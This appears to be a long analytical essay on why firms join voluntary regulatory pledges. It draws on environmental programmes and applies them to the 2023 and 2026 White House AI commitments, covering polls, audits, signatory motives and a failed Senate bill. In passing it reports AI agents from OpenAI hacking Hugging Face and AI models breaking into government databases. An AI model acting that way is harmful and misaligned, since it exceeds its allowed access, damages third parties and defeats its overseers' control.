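Managers may join because they expect it to make the company more profitable, or for other reasons. Share prices give some indication of whether investors think joining is profitable. Karen Fisher-Vanden and Karin Thorburn, in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (2011), studied companies that joined Climate Leaders, an EPA programme whose members set targets for reducing greenhouse gases. When companies announced that they had joined, their share prices fell compared with what the overall market would predict. Share prices did not change significantly for their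 rivals or for companies that joined Ceres, a network with more general environmental commitments.

A fall in share prices is hard to reconcile with the idea that members gain a valuable reputation or send a profitable signal. If investors had thought the goodwill was worth more than the cost of the cuts, prices should have risen. A company that joined to shape a law in its favour should also have gained, at its rivals' expense.

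The implications for forestalling regulation are less simple, because signing can lower a company's share price even if it leaves the company better off than a law would. In Dawson and Segerson's two-company example, investors who had expected the rival to sign would value the company less when it signed instead. They should then also value the rival more, but Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found no such effect on rivals. One more member may have changed the chance of a climate law too little for investors to notice.

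If members were only promising what they already did, their share prices should barely have moved, unless investors hadn't known what members were already spending. A fall is easiest to explain if managers believed in the aim and were willing to spend shareholders' money on it. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also found that companies were more likely to join if their shareholders had weak control over managers. This would be expected if managers believed in the aim, but also if they wanted praise for themselves. Companies whose shareholders had proposed resolutions on climate change were more likely to join too, so some managers may have been trying to appease critics.

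Investors may also have concluded that climate rules would be expensive if a company's managers seemed worried enough about them to join early. The company's share price would then fall even if joining was a sensible response.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Environmental Performance and the Market Value of the Firm* (2010), Brian Jacobs, Vinod Singhal and Ravi Subramanian found that share prices rose when companies announced ISO 14001 certificates but fell when they announced voluntary emission reductions. Investors may place more value on a certificate that business customers ask for than on a promise to pollute less.

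In *Market Effects of Voluntary Climate Action by Firms* (2013), Will Gans and Beat Hintermann studied the Chicago Climate Exchange, a market in which companies volunteered for binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. They found some evidence that companies gained value when they announced they were joining. Members also gained value when the US House of Representatives passed a climate bill in 2009. Investors seem to have thought that membership had prepared these companies for the law, since a company that had joined to forestall it should have lost value.

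### The studies compared

| Study | Motive tested | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Cason, 33/50 | Appeal to consumers | Participants tended to sell to consumers and advertise heavily | Left out boycott risk and inspection history |
| Khanna and Damon, 33/50 | Recognition; avoiding liability and compliance costs | Support for both | One industry |
| Innes and Sam, 33/50 | Regulatory relief, boycotts, forestalling, appeal to consumers | Strong support for relief, weaker for boycotts and forestalling, none for consumers | Mostly large public companies; joining was almost free |
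| Potoski and Prakash, ISO 14001 | Reputation with regulators and neighbours | Inspected facilities with middling records joined most | No measure of pressure from business customers |
| King and Lenox, Responsible Care | Shared reputation; cover for poor performers | Large, famous and dirtier companies joined | Joining the programme meant joining a trade association |
| Delmas and Montes-Sancho, Climate Challenge | Political pressure on early and late joiners | Early joiners made real changes; late joiners were more symbolic | Early joiners may have had cheaper ways to cut emissions |
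| Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, toxic releases | Forestalling | Releases fell more where environmental groups were stronger | State totals, with no data on who signed |
| Berliner and Prakash, Global Compact | Gaining a label cheaply | Members did worse on costly measures | Poor conduct may not have been the plan at signing |
| Coglianese and Nash, EPA programmes | Regulatory relief | The most generous programmes had few members | Few programmes, with very different aims |
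| Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, Climate Leaders | Profit for shareholders | Share prices fell on joining | Joining may reveal other bad news |

### From thousands of factories to a few AI developers

Researchers cannot use Potoski and Prakash's statistical methods to find out why AI companies sign pledges. Potoski and Prakash had data on 151 facilities that joined and more than 3,500 that didn't, which let them separate the effect of size from that of inspections or emissions. The White House's 2026 accord had only six signatories. The leading AI companies also tend to be famous, politically connected and exposed to new laws all at once, so even a complete list of who signed and who refused would not show which trait mattered.

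Researchers can treat a company's absence from 33/50 as a refusal because the EPA has a list of the companies it invited. No such list exists for most AI pledges, since sponsors usually announce who signed but not whom they invited. An AI company missing from a pledge may never have been invited.

The most consistent finding is that large and well-known companies join, which is little help in predicting who will join in a field where nearly all the candidates are large or well known. It does suggest that a famous company's signature on a pledge that demands little needs no special explanation, since almost two-thirds of the big polluters that the EPA approached first agreed to join. Refusals by companies that certainly had the chance to sign, such as those by Microsoft and Amazon in 2026, are more unusual and therefore more informative.

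The evidence on inspections is harder to apply to AI developers. Inspectors had visited American factories for years and could come more or less often. AI developers in the United States have had no comparable inspections, so the hope of fewer inspections can't explain why they signed the White House pledges. The evidence is more relevant to the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories an easier way to show a regulator that they comply with the law.

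Share prices are also less useful for studying AI pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when they signed the White House pledge in 2023. For companies such as Google and Amazon, the cost of the pledge was probably too small relative to the whole business to noticeably affect the share price.

Two of the comparisons can be made with only a few companies. One compares what a company was already doing with what it promised, as Innes and Sam did with emissions before 1991. If an AI developer already ran every test that a pledge requires, its signature is little evidence that it is willing to bear new costs.

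The other comparison is between early and late joiners. Apple signed the 2023 White House pledge a year after the first group and had the lowest disclosure score in Wang and colleagues' study. Its low score resembles the late joiners' symbolic cooperation in Climate Challenge, but Apple had only a few months to publish anything before the study's cutoff.

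## Experiments on whether pledges weaken demand for law

Signing a pledge to forestall regulation works only if the pledge makes a law less likely. Records of who signed can't show whether it does, because pledges tend to appear when a law is already likely. For example, the White House accord of September 2026 came in the same month as a Senate bill to ban superintelligent AI.

Comparing industries with and without pledges can make pledges appear to increase demand for law when they actually reduce it. Suppose a scandal raises public support for a law from 40% to 70%, and companies respond with a pledge that lowers it to 60%. A researcher who compares this industry with one with no scandal or pledge, where support is still 40%, will find support 20 points higher in the industry with the pledge, even though the pledge reduced support by 10 points.

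An experiment avoids the problem by choosing at random who hears about the pledge. If enough people take part, the two groups will be alike on average in their politics, their fears and everything else, so any large difference in their support for a law must come from hearing about the pledge.

### Voters, activists and officials

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments of this kind for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They surveyed voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental law. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists, and the survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, which polls local officials. An earlier version of the study covered six environmental issues, according to a related paper, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019).

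All three groups supported strict regulation less after learning of fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The activists' reaction matters most for whether such programmes forestall a law, since activists are the most likely to organise a campaign for one.

The forestalling model doesn't fully explain the fall in support, though. It predicts that citizens will give up an expensive campaign, not that they will stop wanting the law, and people can express support in a survey with almost no effort.

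One possible explanation is that people expect the law itself to have costs, such as higher prices. Suppose a voter supports a law because she thinks it would bring her benefits worth 10 and costs worth 4. If every company signs a pledge and it delivers benefits worth 7, the law would add only 3, and she no longer supports it. If only half the companies sign and the pledge delivers 3.5, the law would add 6.5, and she still supports it. On this explanation, a pledge has more effect when every company joins because it solves more of the problem. It changes the minds only of people who were fairly close to indifference. A voter who puts the law's costs at 1 supports it in all three cases.

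People may instead conclude, without any such calculation, that the private sector is handling the problem. This is one of the hypotheses that *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* examines. Companies would benefit more from this reaction, because it depends on whether they seem to be trying rather than on how much they do. Malhotra's own summary for Stanford GSB (2019) is closer to this explanation. He suggests that firms may be trying to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are working on the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

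These experiments suggest that pledges reduce demand for law. If pledges had no such effect, a company that signed one to avoid regulation would probably be wasting its money. But the experiments don't show that companies sign to avoid regulation, because a pledge signed out of conviction would reduce demand for law just as much.

The experiments also don't show that legislators would respond as the respondents did. Surveying officials brings the evidence closer to lawmaking, but an official filling in a questionnaire isn't answering to a lobbyist or party leader at that moment, and local officials don't write federal law. Real pledges also attract criticism that respondents don't see when they read a short description of a programme. For example, Wang and colleagues gave low scores to some signatories of the 2023 White House pledge, and news like that could undo the effect.

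### Swiss experiments on companies' conduct abroad

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, studied a different kind of law, one that governs what a country's companies do elsewhere. A company's conduct abroad is normally a matter for the country where it operates, and the international codes on the subject aren't binding, so several rich countries have debated passing such laws. The study found that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure for them, which agrees with the American result in a case where the people harmed live in other countries.

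Switzerland is a useful place to study whether pledges weaken demand for law because its citizens vote directly on many laws. In November 2020, about 50.7% of voters supported an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for harm they cause abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. If a pledge had turned one voter in a hundred against the initiative, it would have lost its popular majority. A shift that small in American opinion would probably not change a vote in Congress.

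Even when pledges reduce pressure for a law, the public may still want outside checks on companies. *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, NRP 73's summary of the wider research project, suggests that policymakers could use public support to demand stronger oversight of schemes that the state and business run together. A company that wants to prevent a law may therefore have to accept more monitoring than it would like.

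### Public opinion on AI self-regulation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether news of an AI pledge changes support for an AI law. In the closest study, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (safety or innovation), a source (governments or technology firms) and a scope (national or international).

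Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred proposals from governments to those from firms by only about 3 points. If the two effects add up, most people would choose a safety rule written by technology firms over an innovation rule written by a government. Even the firms' proposals got average ratings above the neutral midpoint. The preference for government was clear in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Across all seven countries, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for rules on AI in the workplace.

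This suggests that companies could satisfy some of the public's demand by promising safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should develop a regulation, so a respondent could reasonably imagine a binding rule drafted by firms. They didn't ask whether people would want a law less after companies made a promise.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that likely American voters mostly prefer government oversight of AI to voluntary measures when asked to choose between them. In the June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Government-led safety standards were preferred to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, but it published its questions in full.

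The same survey has some indirect evidence on forestalling, because it offered one strict measure against two different alternatives.

| Strict measure | Alternative | Chose the strict measure | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
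| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A moderate alternative can evidently draw many people away from a drastic one, as a company trying to forestall a ban would hope. But the moderate alternative to the AI ban was also compulsory. A voluntary pledge would probably win over fewer people, because voluntary review did badly against required review.

Distrust is one likely reason. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans didn't trust the leaders of AI companies in a Quinnipiac University poll taken from 24 to 27 September 2026, just before the White House accord. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they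 were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 33% weren't sure and might still be open to persuasion.

It is less clear that winning people's trust would reduce their demand for law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in most of its statistical models that people who trusted AI companies more wanted less regulation, but the result depended on whether the model included how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

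Demand for law was still high after the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter government regulation of AI, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). Later that month, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reported 66% support for more regulation, up six points since December 2025, with 12% wanting less.

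The accord may still have held down support for a law, which might otherwise have risen further after the frightening news of the preceding months, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Alternatively, many respondents may not have heard of the accord, or may have noticed, as 商傳媒 did, that it set out no consequences for breaking it. A pollster could separate these explanations by describing the accord to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone whether they wanted a law.

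The polls suggest that a pledge would need to include independent outside review to have a chance of reducing demand for law. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI, and 89% of Verasight's respondents wanted outside reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release. The signatories of the 2026 accord agreed to outside assessments. They may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to calm the public would have good reason to offer the same thing. Accepting audits is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that a company isn't trying to forestall regulation.

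### Laboratory games with a threatened tax

Surveys test how the public reacts to a pledge. Economists have used laboratory games to test how polluters react to a threat.

The games are based on a problem in farming. Rain washes fertiliser from many farms into the same river, where inspectors can measure the total pollution but not how much came from each farm. Segerson and Wu (2006) proposed first letting the farms try to meet a pollution target for the whole river voluntarily. If they miss it, the government imposes an "ambient tax", which each farm pays according to the river's total pollution rather than its own.

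Suppose, with invented numbers, that four farms share a river. Each can pay 10 to cut its pollution, and the river meets the target only if all four do. The table compares two threats. Under the fixed threat, each farm pays 30 if the group misses the target. Under the rising threat, each farm pays 12 for every farm that didn't cut.

| Other farms that cut | Fixed threat: cost if you cut | Fixed threat: cost if you don't | Rising threat: cost if you cut | Rising threat: cost if you don't |
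|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 46 | 48 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 12 |

The fixed threat works like a pledge that needs every company's signature, so the group can settle on either everyone cutting or nobody cutting. With the rising threat, cutting always costs a company 2 less than not cutting, so the outcome where nobody cuts is no longer stable.

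Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, had the same aim. They developed a version of the threat that can be set so that meeting the target is the only stable outcome when every polluter looks ahead and acts in its own interest. They tested this version and Segerson and Wu's in the laboratory. The outcome depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could talk to each other.

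The example shows why both could matter. Suppose a farmer facing the fixed threat thinks each of the other three will cut with the same probability, independently of the others. Cutting is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 69%. If the threatened payment is 90 instead of 30, the probability only has to be above about 48%, so a harsher threat makes cooperation sensible for people who trust each other less. Talking can increase that trust. A farmer who promises to cut has no reason to break the promise if the others keep theirs, because the tax would cost more than the cut.

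The rising threat also has to be severe enough. If the penalty were 8 for each missing farm instead of 12, each farmer would save 2 by doing nothing, so all four would do nothing and each would pay 32 instead of 10.

Earlier experiments found that when a tax on pollution above a set threshold was already in force, participants cut pollution by about the amount that was best for society, whether or not they could talk to each other. Talking seems to matter more when the tax is only a threat, because people then need to know what the others will do.

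The finding on severity also fits the prevailing view, discussed in Segerson's (2018) review of regulatory threats, that pledges need a strong threat behind them. It doesn't contradict Lyon and Maxwell's objection to that view, because their objection depends on a campaign for a law that might fail, whereas participants in the laboratory know that a tax will follow if they miss the target.

AI companies have rarely faced a threat that definite. Before the White House accord, nobody knew what law would follow if the companies refused to sign. Participants in a game also have little at stake beyond the money the experimenter pays them. The games show that a clear threat can bring a group to act together, but not how much of a real company's decision to sign comes from the threat rather than from its customers, staff or leaders' beliefs.

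## Case evidence: why AI companies signed the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Copies spread to YouTube, Twitter and other sites faster than the companies could take them down. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to work together against terrorist and violent extremist content online. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter were among the companies that signed.

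A shock like this damages the reputation of every platform and makes laws more likely, so a joint pledge soon afterwards fits both the idea that companies sign to protect a shared reputation and the idea that they sign to forestall regulation. In April Australia had already made it a crime for platforms not to remove such material quickly, with fines of up to a tenth of annual turnover. Pressure from the companies' home government explains much less, because most of the companies were American and the United States didn't join the Call until 2021. The White House pledges on AI also followed public alarm, but the home government sponsored them.

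### How the 2023 pledge came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI became a political issue within months. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them they had a moral as well as a legal responsibility to make their products safe. Twelve days later Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that he wanted a government agency to license the most capable models. White House officials, including the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, then worked out the text of the 2023 pledge with those four companies and with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection.

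Wang and colleagues detail the eight commitments the seven companies made. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they agreed to study risks to society and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

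Part of this described what the leading companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and in April had started paying people to report security flaws.

The scope of the pledge also kept the immediate burden low. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4, so a company could sign without changing its existing products. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July wording, the pledge would not have covered a company with weaker models until it built one that surpassed the best available in July.

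The companies also said that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. A company hoping to prevent a law had no reason to want that sentence, but it lost nothing by accepting it. An executive order followed in October 2023.

### What the promises cost

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording, to find out what the signatories did next. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

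The scoring was generous in giving Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But companies got no credit for anything they hadn't made public, which was harsh because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information.

Behind the average of 53%, performance on individual promises ranged from universal to nil.

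| Promise | Signatories with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
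| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises that every company kept required almost nothing of them. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, and all 16 companies met the promise about a forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Of the 16, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly, which is a real burden for a company with trade secrets.

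Signatories also did badly on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if, as it also reports, 11 companies scored zero and none got full credit.) Good security is expensive, so some of these companies may have decided to save the money. Others may have kept quiet about their defences to avoid helping thieves. Several hardly develop models, so the promise required almost nothing of them from the start. The same was true of the promise to mark sound and images for the many companies that got full credit because they had no models that produce either.

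The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. These six averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, the same month they signed the pledge, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members' higher scores may simply reflect their size, since they have the most staff to write safety reports. Club theory suggests another explanation, that the leaders needed a smaller club with a better reputation once the White House let in companies with less to lose, but the founders set up the forum before the September signatories joined the pledge.

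The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group did anyway. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37%. That one case is weak evidence that being a leading developer mattered more than signing early. However, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which would have hurt any company's record.

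The scores suggest that signing required little of most companies. The leaders had already been doing much of what they promised, and nobody checked whether the others did it. Favourable headlines and a photograph with the president could have been reason enough to sign.

Apple's timing fits this account. It didn't sign until July 2024, after announcing its own AI product, Apple Intelligence. It had suffered no obvious harm from staying out, and it signed once it had a product that the pledge might help sell.

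### The 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the hacking of Hugging Face in July and increasingly common reports of AI models breaking into government databases. On 29 September, the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

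OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, ranging from a company's internal controls and reviews to outside evaluators and independent oversight by its board. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and includes the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

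That last sentence is weaker than the equivalent one in the 2023 pledge. The 2023 signatories treated their pledge as a stopgap until regulation arrived, while the 2026 signatories agreed only that regulation might one day be sensible. A company trying to forestall a law would prefer the 2026 wording, but a company that wanted a law might still have thought it was the best text this president would sign.

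The administration had already made a voluntary arrangement with AI developers that year before the accord. An executive order of 2 June had led to a framework for federal reviews of the most advanced systems. The government kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, urged him to publish it. Confidential cooperation may win a company goodwill among officials, but it doesn't improve the company's reputation with customers or voters. After a summer of frightening news, companies that wanted to calm the public needed a pledge they could sign publicly.

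The accord had no deadlines at first. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check those controls.

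The new dates make the accord more demanding than it looked in September, which matters for judging the companies' motives. A company that had signed only for publicity could have let the subject drop once attention moved on, but all six accepted a timetable that outsiders can check. However, the White House had announced the accord with great ceremony, and refusing the next step would have embarrassed the president. By December, leaving was therefore probably harder than never joining would have been.

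### The bill that failed on the same day

While the chief executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety measures compulsory. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

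Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, that he preferred a role for "independent judges", and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Warner's bill would almost certainly have failed even without the accord. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early that morning, before the lunch, that negotiations between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were already at a standstill. Cruz said that a committee could take up their bill only after the November elections. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without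 a consensus and a president who opposed regulation.

The immediate threat of a federal law was therefore small, but companies had reasons to worry about the following months. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop the release of unsafe models. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In a newspaper article on the day of the signing, Hawley also called for compulsory testing before release. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

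Another accident could have led to a law sooner. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the elections. Two days after Cruz's objection, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner had vowed to keep pressing for the bill.

A company that looks ahead can have good reason to sign a pledge even when no law is close. Suppose a law would cost it 100, and it puts the chance of one at 2% before the elections and 30% in the two years after them. A pledge that costs 3 and lowers the later chance from 30% to 25% saves the company 5 on average, so it is worth signing even before the elections. This is consistent with Lyon and Maxwell's point that a modest threat can produce a modest pledge. But because some future threat can nearly always be found, the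 same reasoning could make almost any pledge look like an attempt to forestall a law.

The companies' public statements seem to count against the idea that they signed to forestall a law, since they were asking for one. Two weeks before the signing, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's urgent warnings about AI running into "political intransigence" in Washington. But a chief executive could safely ask for regulation while the president opposed it. Each signatory's lobbying for or against Warner's bill would be better evidence, because the bill was a written proposal with deadlines.

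### Enough in itself, or a start

The accord's supporters disagreed about its purpose from the first day. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised no legislation. On this view, the companies had given the public a reason for confidence and Congress could wait, which is what companies that signed to forestall regulation would hope for.

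The sentence about future laws is more important for Amodei, who called the accord "a start". Some politicians shared this view. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, spoke of "getting the process started" and thought that officials could work out with the industry which self-imposed rules it could accept. He suggested some kind of certification, perhaps modelled on international quality standards. Using a pledge in this way helps to write a law, as the stepping-stone view predicts, but it also lets the companies choose where the law starts.

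Schatz thought it unrealistic to expect the companies to regulate themselves. He asked why anyone should trust "companies that are rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to do so when they could maximise the value of their shares instead. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked him why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves.

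The better defences of a pledge support having one while a law takes shape, but they don't show that the pledge makes the law unnecessary. A company can act on a pledge at once, whereas Congress had no bill that could pass. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 pledge, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and think about more than their legal risk. Cruz warned against legislating hastily, and a detailed law written in a panic might well have locked in the wrong practices.

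The share sales that Schatz remarked on may also have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to sign. In its leaked prospectus, Basu reports, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. A company in that position has an unusual need to reassure prospective shareholders, and investors understand outside audits and independent boards. OpenAI had put off its IPO until it could make confident decisions about safety. For these two companies, investors may have been as important an audience as senators. The same motive can't explain why Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, because they had sold shares to the public long before.

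### Companies that did not sign

Eleven of the 16 companies that signed in 2023 did not sign the 2026 accord. Most of them, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, never seriously competed to build the most advanced models, and the White House may not have wanted them to sign. The leading Chinese and French developers, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, signed neither pledge. Foreign companies could join in 2023, and the Canadian company Cohere and the British company Stability AI both did.

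The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the signatories is harder to explain. Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch, so the White House probably didn't shut their companies out, though their presence doesn't prove that officials asked them to sign. Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, signed the accord, so it wasn't limited to companies whose main business is building models.

Amazon had signed the White House pledge on the power costs of data centres in March 2026, so a dislike of making promises to this president doesn't explain its absence either. In that pledge, technology companies promised to keep their electricity demand from raising other people's bills. The motive for signing it is easier to see, because a company that wants to build a data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and neighbours who expect higher bills can get in the way of all three. A company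 that keeps the promise therefore gets much of the benefit itself, at the site where it wants to build. Utilities and their state regulators can also see who has paid for a new power line, whereas few outsiders can see how thoroughly a developer has tested a model.

The September accord offers no such private reward. If it calms the public or Congress, Microsoft and Amazon benefit too. Both also have a large stake in a signatory, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so they share in those companies' gains. Free riding plausibly explains why they stayed out. Another possible reason is legal caution about what "independent" oversight would commit their boards to, and nothing in the public record rules this out.

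### A club without outsiders

The accord's label can't help a customer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three have it. It could distinguish them from Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, but those two would have had a strong reason to sign if large customers cared about the label. The 2023 list was more useful as a club, at least to obscure members such as Scale AI and Cohere, whose names appeared beside Google's.

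The idea that AI companies share a reputation fits the events of 2026 much better. The best-known hacking incident involved OpenAI's agents, yet Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord. A company that expects to be regulated for a rival's mistakes has good reason to organise a joint response. Nvidia's signature also fits this explanation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a law that slowed all AI developers would hurt it no matter which developer had prompted the law, and it gains a little from each developer's good behaviour.

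As with Responsible Care, companies that stay out get the same protection as those that sign. The explanation therefore works best for companies like Nvidia, whose success depends on that of the whole industry.

### What an unaudited promise signals

Outsiders could learn almost nothing about how careful a company was from its signature in 2023. Apple and OpenAI, whose scores were at opposite ends of the range, had signed the same text, with no inspections or penalties. Outsiders had to wait for the published record to tell the two companies apart.

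The 2026 signatories promised outside evaluation, which should help. But OpenAI, the company with the most public failures, signed on the same terms as everyone else, so signing still doesn't distinguish one company from another. The audits would have to do that, and their value depends on who does them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The commentary is by someone who sells audits and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

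Suppose, as in the earlier example, that real compliance costs a careful company 2 and a careless one 8, and that a clean audit is worth 5 to either. If every auditor is strict, only the careful company will comply to get a clean audit. Now suppose a lenient auditor will pass anyone for a fee of 1. The careless company gains 4 by hiring that auditor, and outsiders who can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones no longer know whether a company with a clean audit really complies. The careful company might still hire a strict auditor, but only if outsiders can tell the difference. The standards due in January 2027 could prevent this problem if they cover auditors as well as companies' internal controls.

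A company that wanted its audit to work as a signal would ask for strict rules about who may conduct it and publish the full results, whereas one that wanted only to have been audited would be content to choose its own firm and release a summary. The six companies' choices in these months should be better evidence of their motives than the signing ceremony was.

### A favour, a demand or a draft

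The companies may have found it hard to refuse. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the accord, and two of the signatories had particular reasons to keep him happy. The federal government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become what Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman". It would also have been awkward for Anthropic to campaign for safety while declining a safety pledge, even a weak one.

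Most of the evidence on the 2026 pledge points away from compulsion, though. The day before the signing, Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the visiting chief executives to be "fêted" rather than reprimanded. If Zuckerberg drafted the text, the industry was telling the White House what it was prepared to promise. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch and left without signing. The 2023 pledge looks more like an official demand, because the White House summoned the companies and was already preparing to act, although Apple was still able to wait a year before signing.

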